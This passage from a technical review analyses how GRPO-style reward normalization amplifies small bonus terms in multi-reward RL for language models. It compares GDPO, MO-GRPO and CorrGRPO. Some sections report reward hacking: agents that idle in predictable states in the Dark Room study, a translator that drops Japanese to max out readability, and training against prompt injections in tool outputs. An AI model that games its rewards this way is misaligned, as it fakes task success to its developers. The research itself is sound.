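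Making the bonus smaller does not reduce its effect in the all-correct group. With a bonus of 0.01, the gap in the mixed group shrinks to 0.02, but the advantages in the all-correct group are still +1 and −1, so the effective weights now differ by a factor of a hundred. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the general result. If a bonus has coefficient $\lambda$ and its unweighted scores have standard deviation $s_b$, a group whose responses score the same on everything else has standard deviation $\lambda s_b$, and dividing by it cancels $\lambda$ from the advantage. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor, so $\lambda$ no longer cancels once $\lambda s_b$ is about as small as that constant.) The paper also points out that the bonus has a benefit here, because without it such a group would produce no update.

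Groups in which every answer is correct become more common as a model gets better at its task. If it answers a question correctly half the time, about 6 percent of groups of four answers are all correct. At 90 percent accuracy, about 66 percent are. A bonus that had little effect early in training can therefore drive most of the updates later, even if its weight stays the same.

Training also makes responses 2 and 4 in the all-correct group less likely, even though they are correct. The same can happen in a group with one wrong answer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) considers groups in which 15 of 16 responses are correct. A correct response then scores only 1/16 (0.0625) of a point above the group's average for correctness, so its advantage turns negative if its length penalty is more than 0.0625 above the group's average penalty. The paper sets the penalty's strength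 so that a top-scoring response of average length keeps a non-negative advantage, though the advantage can still be negative when every response has the top score.

The risk is greater in groups where every answer is wrong. If the reward also penalizes length, the shortest wrong answer gets a large positive advantage, and the model learns to end its attempts sooner. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes this as a runaway loop and reports that a penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough to cause a collapse. Its remedy starts by applying the length signal only to correct responses.

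When the only reward is 0 or 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation does not cause such extremes. Among eight responses that are not all alike, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the effect of the division varies by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) contrasts this with a fractional reward, the share of people who named a recommended item. If only one response in a group earns any reward, it gets the same advantage whether 1 of 40 people chose its item or all 40 did. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, but another, with a length control, trained normally. The paper therefore treats the fortyfold amplification as a worst case.

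The differences that remain after the large ones disappear may also be noise. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry model, whose scores are noisy and can cluster tightly. It made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise. Ge and colleagues defend the division on the grounds that a small variance makes a longer step safe, but their argument covers only a single reward for correctness. When a bonus is added, the variance may be small only because the bonus is small.

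Another remedy is to drop groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, as DAPO does. *APR* (2026), which penalizes redundant reasoning, adopts this filter for this reason. The filter must be based on correctness alone, because total rewards in an all-correct group differ whenever the bonuses differ.

### The Dark Room study

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied amplification in agents, which take many steps to complete a task. The main test was ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. An episode lasted at most 50 steps and earned 10 points for success and none for failure. Rewards this sparse make learning slow, and a common response is to add a *shaping reward*, a small extra payment meant to guide the agent. At each step, Wang's agents predicted features of their next observation, such as their location, and a program scored the prediction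 as $\Phi_t$, between 0 and 1. The shaping reward for the step was

$$\lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

The intermediate scores cancel over an episode, leaving $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$, so the agent can gain or lose at most 0.1 in total from this term, a hundredth of the reward for success.

The study consisted of 74 *arms*, or separately configured training runs, mostly with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With ordinary GRPO and a constant $\lambda$, ALFWorld success fell to zero at all three sizes within the first 85 of 150 training steps. The collapsed agents predicted their observations perfectly but used all 50 steps of each episode without completing the task. One repeated its previous action 93 percent of the time and visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for an agent that had not collapsed. The title refers to a philosophical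 puzzle about why an agent that minimizes surprise would not stay in a dark room.

When all four attempts at a task fail, they get the same task reward, so most of the variation between them can come from the prediction reward. The division enlarges that variation, so the agent learns to stay where observations are predictable. It then succeeds less often, which produces more all-failure groups and strengthens the effect. In two runs where Wang tracked the share of all-failure groups, it rose to 100 percent and stayed there.

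The table shows the main arms for the 4-billion-parameter model, with success rates averaged over the last six validation checks.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, $\lambda = 0.03$ | 0.0% |
| Prediction reward, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 1.0% |
| $\lambda = 0.1$, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
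| No prediction reward and no division | 52.6% |
| $\lambda = 0.1$, all-failure groups dropped | 39.6% |
| $\lambda = 0.1$, terms normalized separately, prediction term capped | 31.2% |

Reducing the prediction reward's coefficient tenfold did not help, and the largest advantages stayed between 7 and 9. The coefficient cancels, as it did with the length bonus, but only while the prediction reward dominates the spread of rewards within the group. That spread also includes a 0.1 penalty for invalid actions. Runs with that penalty but no prediction reward trained normally.

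Leaving out the division from the start brought success back to the level of the runs without a prediction reward, but no higher, so the prediction reward itself contributed nothing. Dropping the all-failure groups helped only partly, as did the separate normalization that Liu and colleagues use in GDPO, which still enlarges small differences within each term. When the division was removed only after a collapse, an agent that had already failed for 70 steps did not recover in another 50.

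In other arms of the experiment, GiGPO, which groups individual steps but still divides by the spread within each group, also collapsed. PPO and a method that standardizes over the whole batch did not, which suggests that the danger lies in dividing by the spread within a group. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of similar variance, success dropped to 23.4 percent but never got stuck at zero, so a full collapse seems to require a signal that the agent can learn to control. Most arms ran only once, on one family of models and with one kind of prediction reward. Still, healthy runs with different random seeds differed by at most 17 points, far less than the gap between 50 percent and zero.

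The software's grouping made the amplification worse. It computed one mean and one standard deviation over all the steps of the four attempts, up to 200 values, instead of over the four episode totals. Treating steps as separate samples removed the protection that the cancelling scores were supposed to give. If the prediction score alternates between 0 and 1, the step rewards alternate between +0.1 and −0.1. Their sum is close to zero, so they would barely change an episode total. As separate values, they have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and dividing by it turns them into advantages of about +1 and −1.

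Pooling more values also raises the largest advantage that any one value can have. This maximum occurs when one value differs from $n-1$ identical ones. With the sample standard deviation, its advantage is then $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.5 for four values and about 14 for 200. The advantages that Wang measured would have been impossible with four episode totals. No arm tested totals instead, so we don't know how much pooling contributed. But $\lambda$ cancels for totals as well, so pooling probably made the problem worse rather than causing it.

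### Correlated rewards and the shared denominator

Rewards that conflict can produce large advantages even when no single term is small. The variance of a total is

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j),$$

so negative covariance shrinks the denominator that every response in the group shares. For two terms that each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, the denominator is $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$. A response whose total is one point above the mean gets an advantage of 0.58 if $\rho$ is 0.5, 0.71 if it is 0, 1.00 if it is −0.5, and 2.24 if it is −0.9. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to differences in total reward on prompts where the terms conflict most, although those differences tend to be small there and depend heavily on the chosen exchange rate.

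Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, consider it useful for the size of an update to respond to correlation. Their objection is that covariance also depends on scale. In their example, two of three rewards are almost perfectly correlated, at 0.98, but the other reward varies so widely that its variance makes up 91 percent of the total's. The denominator hardly reflects the close relationship between the first two. CorrGRPO keeps the numerator and replaces each covariance in the denominator with a correlation:

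$$A^{\text{CorrGRPO}} = \frac{R - \mu}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}}}.$$

Each term that varies within the group adds 1 to the sum because its correlation with itself is 1, and a term that does not vary adds nothing. In the example, the denominator falls from 3.94 to 2.32.

CorrGRPO leaves the numerator unchanged, so it multiplies all of a group's GRPO advantages by the same positive number. This changes how much each group counts relative to the others, but it does not correct for unequal variance between reward terms. The independent terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5 still have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage.

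The correction removes most of the amplification in the length-bonus example. When all four responses are correct, only the bonus varies, so the denominator is 1 and the bonus creates a gap of 0.1. In the mixed group, correctness and the bonus are uncorrelated, so the denominator is $\sqrt{2}$ and the gap is 0.07. The bonus's effective weight now differs between the two groups by a factor of 1.4 instead of 10. Its coefficient also no longer cancels, so reducing the bonus reduces its effect.

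Advantages can become very large when rewards of unequal size conflict strongly. Suppose two of four responses earn only a reward worth 1 and the other two earn only a reward worth 0.5. The correlation between the rewards is −1, so the four entries of the correlation matrix add up to zero. The published code adds only $10^{-6}$ to this sum and divides by the square root, 0.001, so totals that lie 0.25 from the mean become advantages of ±250. If the two rewards were equal, as in the paper's runs on agent security, the totals would be identical and the advantages zero.

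Hu and colleagues tested the method on models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In programming, with seven reward terms, its average pass rate on four benchmarks was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO's. In tool calling, the share of completely correct calls rose by 1.4 to 4.2 points on a test set of only 80 examples from the training domain, and by 1.1 to 3.9 points on a separate benchmark. In the agent-security runs, models earned reward for completing the user's task and for resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. A combined measure of the two rose from 60.1 to 89.6 percent for the smallest model but fell from 80.3 to 79.6 percent for the largest. On a separate benchmark of these attacks, the attack success rate fell for all three models, for instance from 13.5 to 6.2 percent.

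Some of these gains may come from smaller updates rather than from handling correlation better. In the programming runs, the weighted rewards add up to at most 1.5, so the total's standard deviation cannot be much above 0.75. When all seven terms vary and none conflict, CorrGRPO's denominator is at least $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, which makes its advantages less than a third the size of GRPO's. A comparison with Dr. GRPO, which also avoids dividing by a small standard deviation, would help separate the two explanations, but the main experiments do not include one. Adding the correction to other methods changed the average pass rate in programming only slightly. It rose by 1.3 points with CISPO, which limits updates in a different way, and by 0.2 with DAPO, and fell by 0.7 with GDPO.

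## Normalizing each reward before adding

CorrGRPO changes only the divisor that all the reward terms share. To correct for unequal variance, a method has to rescale the terms before it adds them. Ichihara and colleagues proposed this in September 2025 as MO-GRPO. MO-GRPO takes the $K$ reward terms one at a time, subtracting the group's mean for that term and dividing by the group's standard deviation for that term. The advantage is the sum of these standardized scores:

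$$A^{\text{MO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

This is *separate normalization*. Ordinary GRPO uses *sum-first normalization*, which adds the raw rewards and then standardizes the total.

Each standardized score has a variance of 1, so the standard deviations drop out of the formula for a term's correlation with the advantage. If $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between terms $i$ and $j$, then

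$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A^{\text{MO}}) = \frac{1+\sum_{j\neq i}\rho_{ij}}{\sqrt{K+\sum_{j}\sum_{l\neq j}\rho_{jl}}}.$$

If the $K$ reward terms are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the MO-GRPO advantage. For two independent terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5, both correlations are 0.71, compared with 0.20 and 0.98 under GRPO. If the two terms have a correlation of −0.5 with each other, both have a correlation of 0.50 with the MO-GRPO advantage, whereas the GRPO advantage is negatively correlated with the term whose standard deviation is 1.

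Two terms always have equal influence, but with three or more, each term's influence depends on how the terms overlap. Suppose two reward models measure nearly the same quality and have a correlation of 0.98, while a third term is independent of both. The near-duplicates then each have a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, compared with 0.45 for the third term, so the duplicated quality counts about twice. A term can even have a negative correlation with the advantage, for instance if its correlation with each of two other terms is −0.6 and those two have a correlation of 0.5 with each other.

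Normalizing each reward separately also makes the result independent of the rewards' units. Replacing $R_i$ with $aR_i+b$, where $a$ is positive, leaves its standardized score unchanged. Summing the rewards before normalizing doesn't have this property, because rescaling one reward changes its weight in the total.

The same invariance cancels any weight a developer puts on a raw reward, so any weighting has to happen after normalization. MO-GRPO gives every reward the same weight, and Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a poor fit when one reward matters more or one reward model is less reliable.

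### Weights and the batch step in GDPO

Liu and colleagues, at NVIDIA, presented GDPO in January 2026 and published it at the ICML conference later that year. It standardizes each term within the group as MO-GRPO does, multiplies the standardized scores by weights and adds them. A final step standardizes the sums over the whole training batch, which contains many groups:

$$A = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{R_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \hat{A} = \frac{A - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)+\epsilon}.$$

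For uncorrelated terms, the correlation with the advantage is now $w_i/\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$, so weights of 1 and 0.5 give 0.89 and 0.45.

Weights applied after separate normalization mean the same thing in every group. In the brevity example, normalizing the sum produced a gap of about 0.2 between two equally correct responses in the mixed group, and 2 when all four responses were correct. Normalizing the rewards separately, then weighting correctness by 1 and brevity by 0.1, makes the gap 0.2 in both groups before the batch step. However, the raw size of the bonus no longer matters, which is why separate normalization only partly protected the agents in Wang's Dark Room study.

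The batch step only rescales the advantages. Subtracting the batch mean changes nothing, because the standardized scores in every group already average zero, and the division then scales every advantage in the batch by the same factor. With $K$ uncorrelated terms of equal weight that vary in every group, the divisor is $\sqrt{K}$, which stops the advantages from growing as a developer adds rewards. Groups in which no reward varies contribute only zeros, which shrinks the divisor. If they make up three quarters of the batch, the advantages in the remaining groups double.

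A common factor like this may not matter much. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that AdamW, the optimizer most developers use, makes training largely insensitive to the scale of the rewards. Yet some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without the batch step, and it is unclear why. CorrGRPO adds so little to GDPO because Hu and colleagues' denominator, when they put it into the batch step, multiplied all the GDPO advantages in a batch by the same number.

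### Does sum-first normalization lose information?

Liu and colleagues argue for GDPO on the grounds that adding rewards before normalizing them loses distinctions between reward combinations. They consider groups of two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The table gives the size of the advantage in each kind of group where the responses differ. The advantage is positive for the better response and negative for the other. The calculation uses the sample standard deviation, as the paper does, and leaves out the batch step.

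| Rewards of the two responses | Totals | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | ±0.71 | ±0.5 | ±0.71 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 0) | 2 and 1 | ±0.71 | ±0.5 | ±0.71 |
| (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 2 and 0 | ±0.71 | ±1 | ±1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO gives the same advantage to a response that earns both rewards as to a response that earns only one. GDPO gives the first an advantage twice as large, which seems right. But the Dr. GRPO column has the same pattern as the GDPO column, with values smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The example therefore supports leaving out the division by the standard deviation as much as it supports normalizing each reward separately.

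Liu and colleagues answer that the two methods differ in larger groups. They count the distinct sets of advantages that each method can produce and find many more for GDPO than for GRPO, with or without the division. But the extra distinctions are not necessarily useful, since adding random noise to the rewards would raise the count further.

The January 2026 paper also gives an example with three responses. The first reward is (1, 1, 0) across the three, and the second is (0, 0, 1). Each response has a total of 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. According to the paper, GDPO would give non-zero advantages. It does not, if the weights are equal:

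| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward, standardized | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.15 |
| Second reward, standardized | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.15 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second reward is 1 minus the first, so the standardized scores are exact opposites. Unequal weights would break the tie, but they would break it for GRPO as well. (Liu and colleagues' project page repeats the two-response example and leaves this one out.)

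Adding more rewards would not change the result in this example either. In a group of three, a 0-or-1 reward that varies has either one success or two, and its standard deviation is the same in both cases. Separate normalization with equal weights therefore only multiplies the Dr. GRPO advantages by a constant. To get non-zero advantages when all the totals are equal, we need at least four responses and three rewards. For example, if the rewards across four responses are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), every response totals 1, but the first two get advantages of +0.15 and the others −0.15 (using the population standard deviation).

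The summary published with the ICML paper has a better example, in which an accurate but verbose response and a brief but wrong one get identical scores. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, one is correct but verbose, four are brief but wrong, and three are neither correct nor brief. GRPO gives the first five the same advantage. Normalizing each reward separately gives the correct response 1.65 and the brief ones 0.62, but the correct response scores higher only because correctness is rarer than brevity in this group. If four responses were correct but verbose and one was brief but wrong, the wrong response would get the 1.65.

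*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026) extends the argument to continuous scores. It proves that under sum-first normalization, if the other responses stay fixed, a response's advantage depends on its own rewards only through their total. Two responses with the same total but different strengths therefore get the same advantage. The weights in a sum set an exchange rate between rewards, so this is a defect only if that rate is wrong. Separate normalization also produces ties, because it gives two responses in the same group the same advantage when their values of $\sum_i w_iR_i/\sigma_i$ are equal.

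### What separate normalization optimizes

That expression is a weighted sum with weights $w_i/\sigma_i$. Liang and colleagues make this point in criticizing GDPO, describing it as implicit reward weighting that lets the gradients of conflicting preferences interfere. Unlike the weights in an ordinary sum, these change from prompt to prompt and as the policy learns. For rewards of 0 or 1, we can work out which objective these changing weights correspond to.

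Let $p$ be the probability that the policy's response to a prompt earns the reward. The policy gradient for the raw reward is $\nabla p$. The standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so in a large group, separate normalization moves the parameters along

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

The equality follows from the chain rule with $u=\sqrt{p}$, since the derivative of $\arcsin u$ is $1/\sqrt{1-u^2}$. With several such rewards, training therefore increases $\sum_i 2w_i\arcsin\sqrt{p_i}$, averaged over the prompts. This is a non-linear scalarization of the success rates, whereas Dr. GRPO increases the weighted sum $\sum_i w_ip_i$.

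| Success rate | Standardized score of a success | Standardized score of a failure | Slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +9.95 | −0.10 | 10.05 |
| 0.1 | +3.00 | −0.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −3.00 | 3.33 |
| 0.99 | +0.10 | −9.95 | 10.05 |

The slope shows how much one point of success rate counts. Suppose the model is correct half the time on some prompt, and the two rewards have equal weights. If it follows the required format 10 percent of the time, an extra percentage point of format compliance counts as much as 1.67 points of correctness. At 50 percent compliance, the two count equally. At 99 percent, a point of compliance counts as much as five points of correctness, although hardly any formatting errors remain, and few designers would deliberately choose weights that change this way.

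Real groups are small, which weakens the effect. When success is very rare, most groups contain no success and produce no update for that term. With $G$ responses, the slope can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$. For a group of eight, that limit is 2.65, and the slope is 1.86 at a success rate of 0.5 and 2.33 at 0.1. Increasing the group size to reduce noise therefore also makes the objective less linear.

The arcsine objective does not always favour balance either. With two equally weighted terms, success rates of 0.3 and 0.3 give 2.32, more than the 2.12 from 0.55 and 0.05, which have the same total. But 0.7 and 0.7 give 3.96, less than the 4.16 from 0.95 and 0.45, again with the same total. The order reverses because the curve is concave below one half and convex above it. When the two rates add up to exactly 1, every split scores the same.

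Continuous rewards have no such formula, because their standard deviation can change independently of their mean. Normalizing each reward separately still measures progress on that reward in units of its current standard deviation.

### MO-GRPO on bandits and translation

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a multi-armed bandit, a toy problem in which a policy repeatedly chooses among actions (here, 50) and receives rewards for each choice. Each action had a fixed true value, and each of three reward terms consisted of this value plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The second term also subtracted a tenth of the first. Over five random seeds, GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the two less noisy terms slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three.

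Normalizing each reward separately works best when the dominant term's extra variance is pure noise, as it is in this problem. If the policy samples the actions about evenly, one extra point of true value raises the plain sum by 2.9, but the noise in that sum has a standard deviation of about 9.1. With standardized scores, the same extra point raises the sum by 1.6, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7. Normalizing therefore increases the signal-to-noise ratio about sevenfold.

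In the translation experiments, which are closer to practice, three models of about 3 billion parameters learned to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The learned metric BLEURT scored accuracy, and a program called jReadability scored readability. The readability scores varied more, so they dominated the sum. Under GRPO, the Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by avoiding difficult Japanese words, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It eventually stopped writing Japanese, and one English output scored 0.99 for readability and still 0.57 for accuracy. With MO-GRPO, Llama averaged 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy.

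GPT-4o-mini then judged each trained model's translations against those of the same model before training. The table shows the share of comparisons the trained model won.

| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |

The two rewards do not fully explain the win rates. For Qwen2.5, Dr. GRPO and MO-GRPO had the same accuracy score and differed by only 0.01 on readability, yet their win rates are 19 points apart. The judge must have responded to something neither reward measures, and no human evaluation checked the judge's choices.

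Translation into Chinese failed in a similar way. Before training, 15 percent of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese. That share rose to 69 percent with GRPO and 71 percent with Dr. GRPO, but fell to 6 percent with MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then fixed the readability reward by adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language. The share dropped to about 1 percent for all three methods, and their win rates became similar, at 71.5 percent for GRPO, 69.6 percent for Dr. GRPO and 74.0 percent for MO-GRPO. Most of MO-GRPO's advantage had come from limiting the damage from a flawed reward.

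In another control, Ichihara and colleagues tested whether the scales have to be recomputed for every group. They estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and kept them fixed during training. This also prevented the reward hacking, and MO-GRPO was only slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group. Fixed scales have to be estimated on suitable data beforehand, though, and the statistics differ between kinds of text. For Llama's Japanese translations, readability averaged 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts.

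When rewards conflict directly, giving them equal influence can mean the model hardly learns. In a test of general instruction following, one reward model favoured long answers and a second reward favoured answers about as long as a reference. GRPO raised Qwen's score on the first from 5.55 to 5.81 and Dr. GRPO raised it to 6.24, but both lowered the length score. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51, with the length score up from 0.42 to 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider it right for the model to stay near its starting point when two important rewards conflict. But a developer willing to accept some extra length would gain almost nothing from that training run.

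### GDPO on tool calling, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on the tool-calling task described earlier, training Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with four responses per prompt. They ran each method five times and tested the trained models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard tool-use benchmark. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 30.2 percent with GRPO and 32.8 percent with GDPO, and the share of correctly formatted responses was 76.3 and 80.7 percent, respectively. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less from GDPO, with accuracy rising from 39.2 to 40.9 percent and correct formatting from 81.6 to 82.2 percent. The correctness reward spans six points and the format reward only one, so part of the gain could come from putting them on similar scales.

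For mathematics, the rewards for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens were both 0 or 1, so unequal ranges can't explain the results. Each prompt had 16 responses. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, followed by the share of responses over the length limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
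| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

For the smallest model, GDPO shortened the responses with almost no loss of accuracy, while GRPO lost more than six points. GDPO was also more accurate than GRPO on the other four benchmarks. With the two larger models, the methods differed by less than a point on those four benchmarks. GRPO was ahead in four of the eight comparisons, GDPO in three, and they tied in one. The paper's statement that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO holds better for length, since GDPO had fewer overlong responses in all fifteen combinations of model and benchmark.

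The arcsine objective predicts GDPO's better results on length. Within about 100 steps, nearly all responses met the length limit. In a group of 16 where one response is too long, half are correct, and the two rewards are uncorrelated, GRPO lowers a response's advantage by 1.8 for either breaking the limit or giving a wrong answer. Separate normalization lowers it by 4.1 for breaking the limit and by 2 for a wrong answer. GDPO therefore pushes hardest on length when few violations are left. This fits Liu and colleagues' training curves for the smallest model, in which the longest response in each batch kept getting shorter under GDPO but grew sharply under GRPO after about 400 steps.

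In programming, GDPO's benefit depended on the number of rewards. With rewards for passing tests and for length, it raised the share of tests passed on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points, and left length violations about the same. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods passed about equally many tests, but GDPO had fewer length violations and bugs on every benchmark. On CodeContests, 2.5 percent of its programs had errors, compared with 3.9 percent for the other method.

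### Why GRPO without the division scored zero on format

Liu and colleagues also ran the tool-calling task five times without dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy was 29.3 percent, close to that of ordinary GRPO. But no response in the benchmark had the correct format, whereas 4.7 percent did before training. They take this as evidence that leaving out the division makes training unstable.

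The ranges of the rewards suggest a more specific cause. The division does not change the balance between the terms within a single group, so the difference must come from how much each group counts. For example, one group might have four equally correct responses, two of which follow the format, while another has four responses with the same format reward and correctness rewards of 3, 3, −3 and −3. The division gives both groups advantages of ±1. Without it, the first group has advantages of ±0.5 and the second has ±3, so correctness counts six times as much as format.

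*SAW* (2026) reports training curves that fit this account. Under ordinary GRPO with equal weights on the same task, correctness levels off early while format keeps changing. Once all the responses in a group receive the same correctness reward, the amplification that ruined Wang's agents becomes useful, because the designer wants the model to learn the format.

A low weight explains slow progress on format better than a fall to zero. Format probably got worse because responses with better tool calls broke the format more often, at least early in training. With such unequal ranges, a weak negative correlation between the two rewards would be enough. If their standard deviations had the same six-to-one ratio as the ranges, any correlation below about −0.17 would make the update favor breaking the format. Running Dr. GRPO with correctness rescaled to between 0 and 1 would test this explanation.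 Leaving out the division is not harmful in general. In Ichihara and colleagues' Japanese translation runs, the judge preferred Dr. GRPO's results to GRPO's for all three models.

### Independent comparisons

Separate normalization is easy to adopt. TRL, a widely used training library, offers it as a setting named "normalize_then_sum", according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Several groups outside NVIDIA have compared it with normalizing after summing on their own tasks.

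Ye and colleagues at Apple reported the largest gain, after training a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images. Their three rewards scored the share of a caption's statements that were correct, its coverage of a reference caption, and the quality of its writing. On DCScore, which measures correctness and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before training, 38.0 after training with the rewards summed and then normalized, and 52.0 with each reward normalized before summing. The sum-first model also scored worse than the untrained one on two other benchmarks, and its captions shrank from an average length of 131 to 96. Shorter captions can more easily avoid incorrect statements, so the correctness reward may have dominated the sum.

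In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion language model, which can fill in many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. They rewarded it for correct answers and for the number of tokens it produced per step. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the full method reached 90.3 percent accuracy at 5.58 tokens per step. Without separate normalization of the two rewards, accuracy fell to 85.3 percent and speed to 4.96 tokens per step.

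The most direct evidence about the mechanism comes from *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics without using correct answers. One reward measured how many of the sampled responses agreed on the final answer, and the other measured the model's confidence in its own tokens. With sum-first normalization, the confidence reward's gradient was 10 to 20 times larger than the agreement reward's throughout training. With separate normalization, the two were of similar size. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 73.0 percent with separate normalization and had fallen to 67.2 percent by step 280. With sum-first normalization, it peaked at 69.4 percent and had fallen to 46.5 percent by the same step.

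Both of those runs also used a penalty on the small share of tokens that most reduce the variety of the model's outputs. When Joarder and colleagues removed the penalty but kept separate normalization, accuracy fell from 56.6 percent at step 240 to 1.1 percent at step 260. Training on the confidence reward alone had collapsed earlier, by step 200. But balancing two rewards does not help once the model learns to score well on both without solving the problem. Each of these results comes from a single run.

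In all three comparisons, the baseline added the rewards at their original scales. Ichihara and colleagues' test with fixed scales suggests that a baseline with better-chosen scales would close part of the gap.

Normalizing rewards separately also doesn't change how credit is assigned within a response. In *MEMCALIB*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to use stored information about a user neither too much nor too little. They point out that GDPO, like GRPO, gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a response applies one remembered fact correctly and wrongly brings in another, the rewards for the two are combined into a single number that applies equally to both passages. Their method still normalizes each reward separately, but it estimates which tokens each remembered fact influenced and concentrates the advantage from that fact's reward on those tokens.

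## Why a larger weight does not guarantee priority

A designer who weights correctness four times as heavily as brevity may still get a model that learns brevity first. A weight sets how much one more point of a reward adds to the total, but how soon the policy gains that point also depends on how easy the reward is to increase.

Suppose each reward is 1 with probability $p = \sigma(z)$ and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts a separate parameter $z$ for each reward. With a plain weighted sum, the gradient for $z$ is $w\,p(1-p)$, where $w$ is the reward's weight. If the model answers 2 percent of questions correctly and keeps half its responses short, the gradients at equal weights are about $0.02w$ for correctness and $0.25w$ for length. Correctness therefore needs about 13 times the weight of length for its parameter to move equally fast. Normalizing each reward separately divides its gradient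 by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which narrows the gap to a factor of about 3.6. The formula also leaves out that a model can earn the length reward on every prompt by learning to stop sooner, while correct answers to different questions require different knowledge.

### The weight sweep in GDPO

Liu and colleagues tested whether weights could protect the harder reward, correctness. In their mathematics runs, the smallest model's correctness fell early in training, while the model was learning to stay within the length limit. They then trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with GDPO, which applies weights after normalization, using a correctness weight of 1 and four length weights. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, followed by the share of responses over the limit. Before training, these were 55.4 and 85.6 percent.

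| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% |

Halving the weight on the length reward hardly changed the number of violations, which clearly increased only at a weight of 0.25. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model tends to maximize the easier reward unless the weights differ enough to make up for the difference in difficulty.

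But the weights explain much of this result. With equal weights, GDPO gave up 2.3 points of accuracy and brought another 85.4 percent of responses within the limit. Even at a length weight of 0.25, the lowest tested, that many short responses add as much reward as about 21 points of accuracy. A policy that keeps nearly all responses short therefore comes close to maximizing the weighted sum. At that weight, four short responses count as much as one correct answer, so correctness still doesn't take priority over length.

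### Paying for brevity only in correct answers

A *conditioned reward* comes closer to putting correctness first. It pays $r_k$ only if another reward $r_l$ reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_k = r_k \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,r_l \ge t\,].$$

The last factor is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not.

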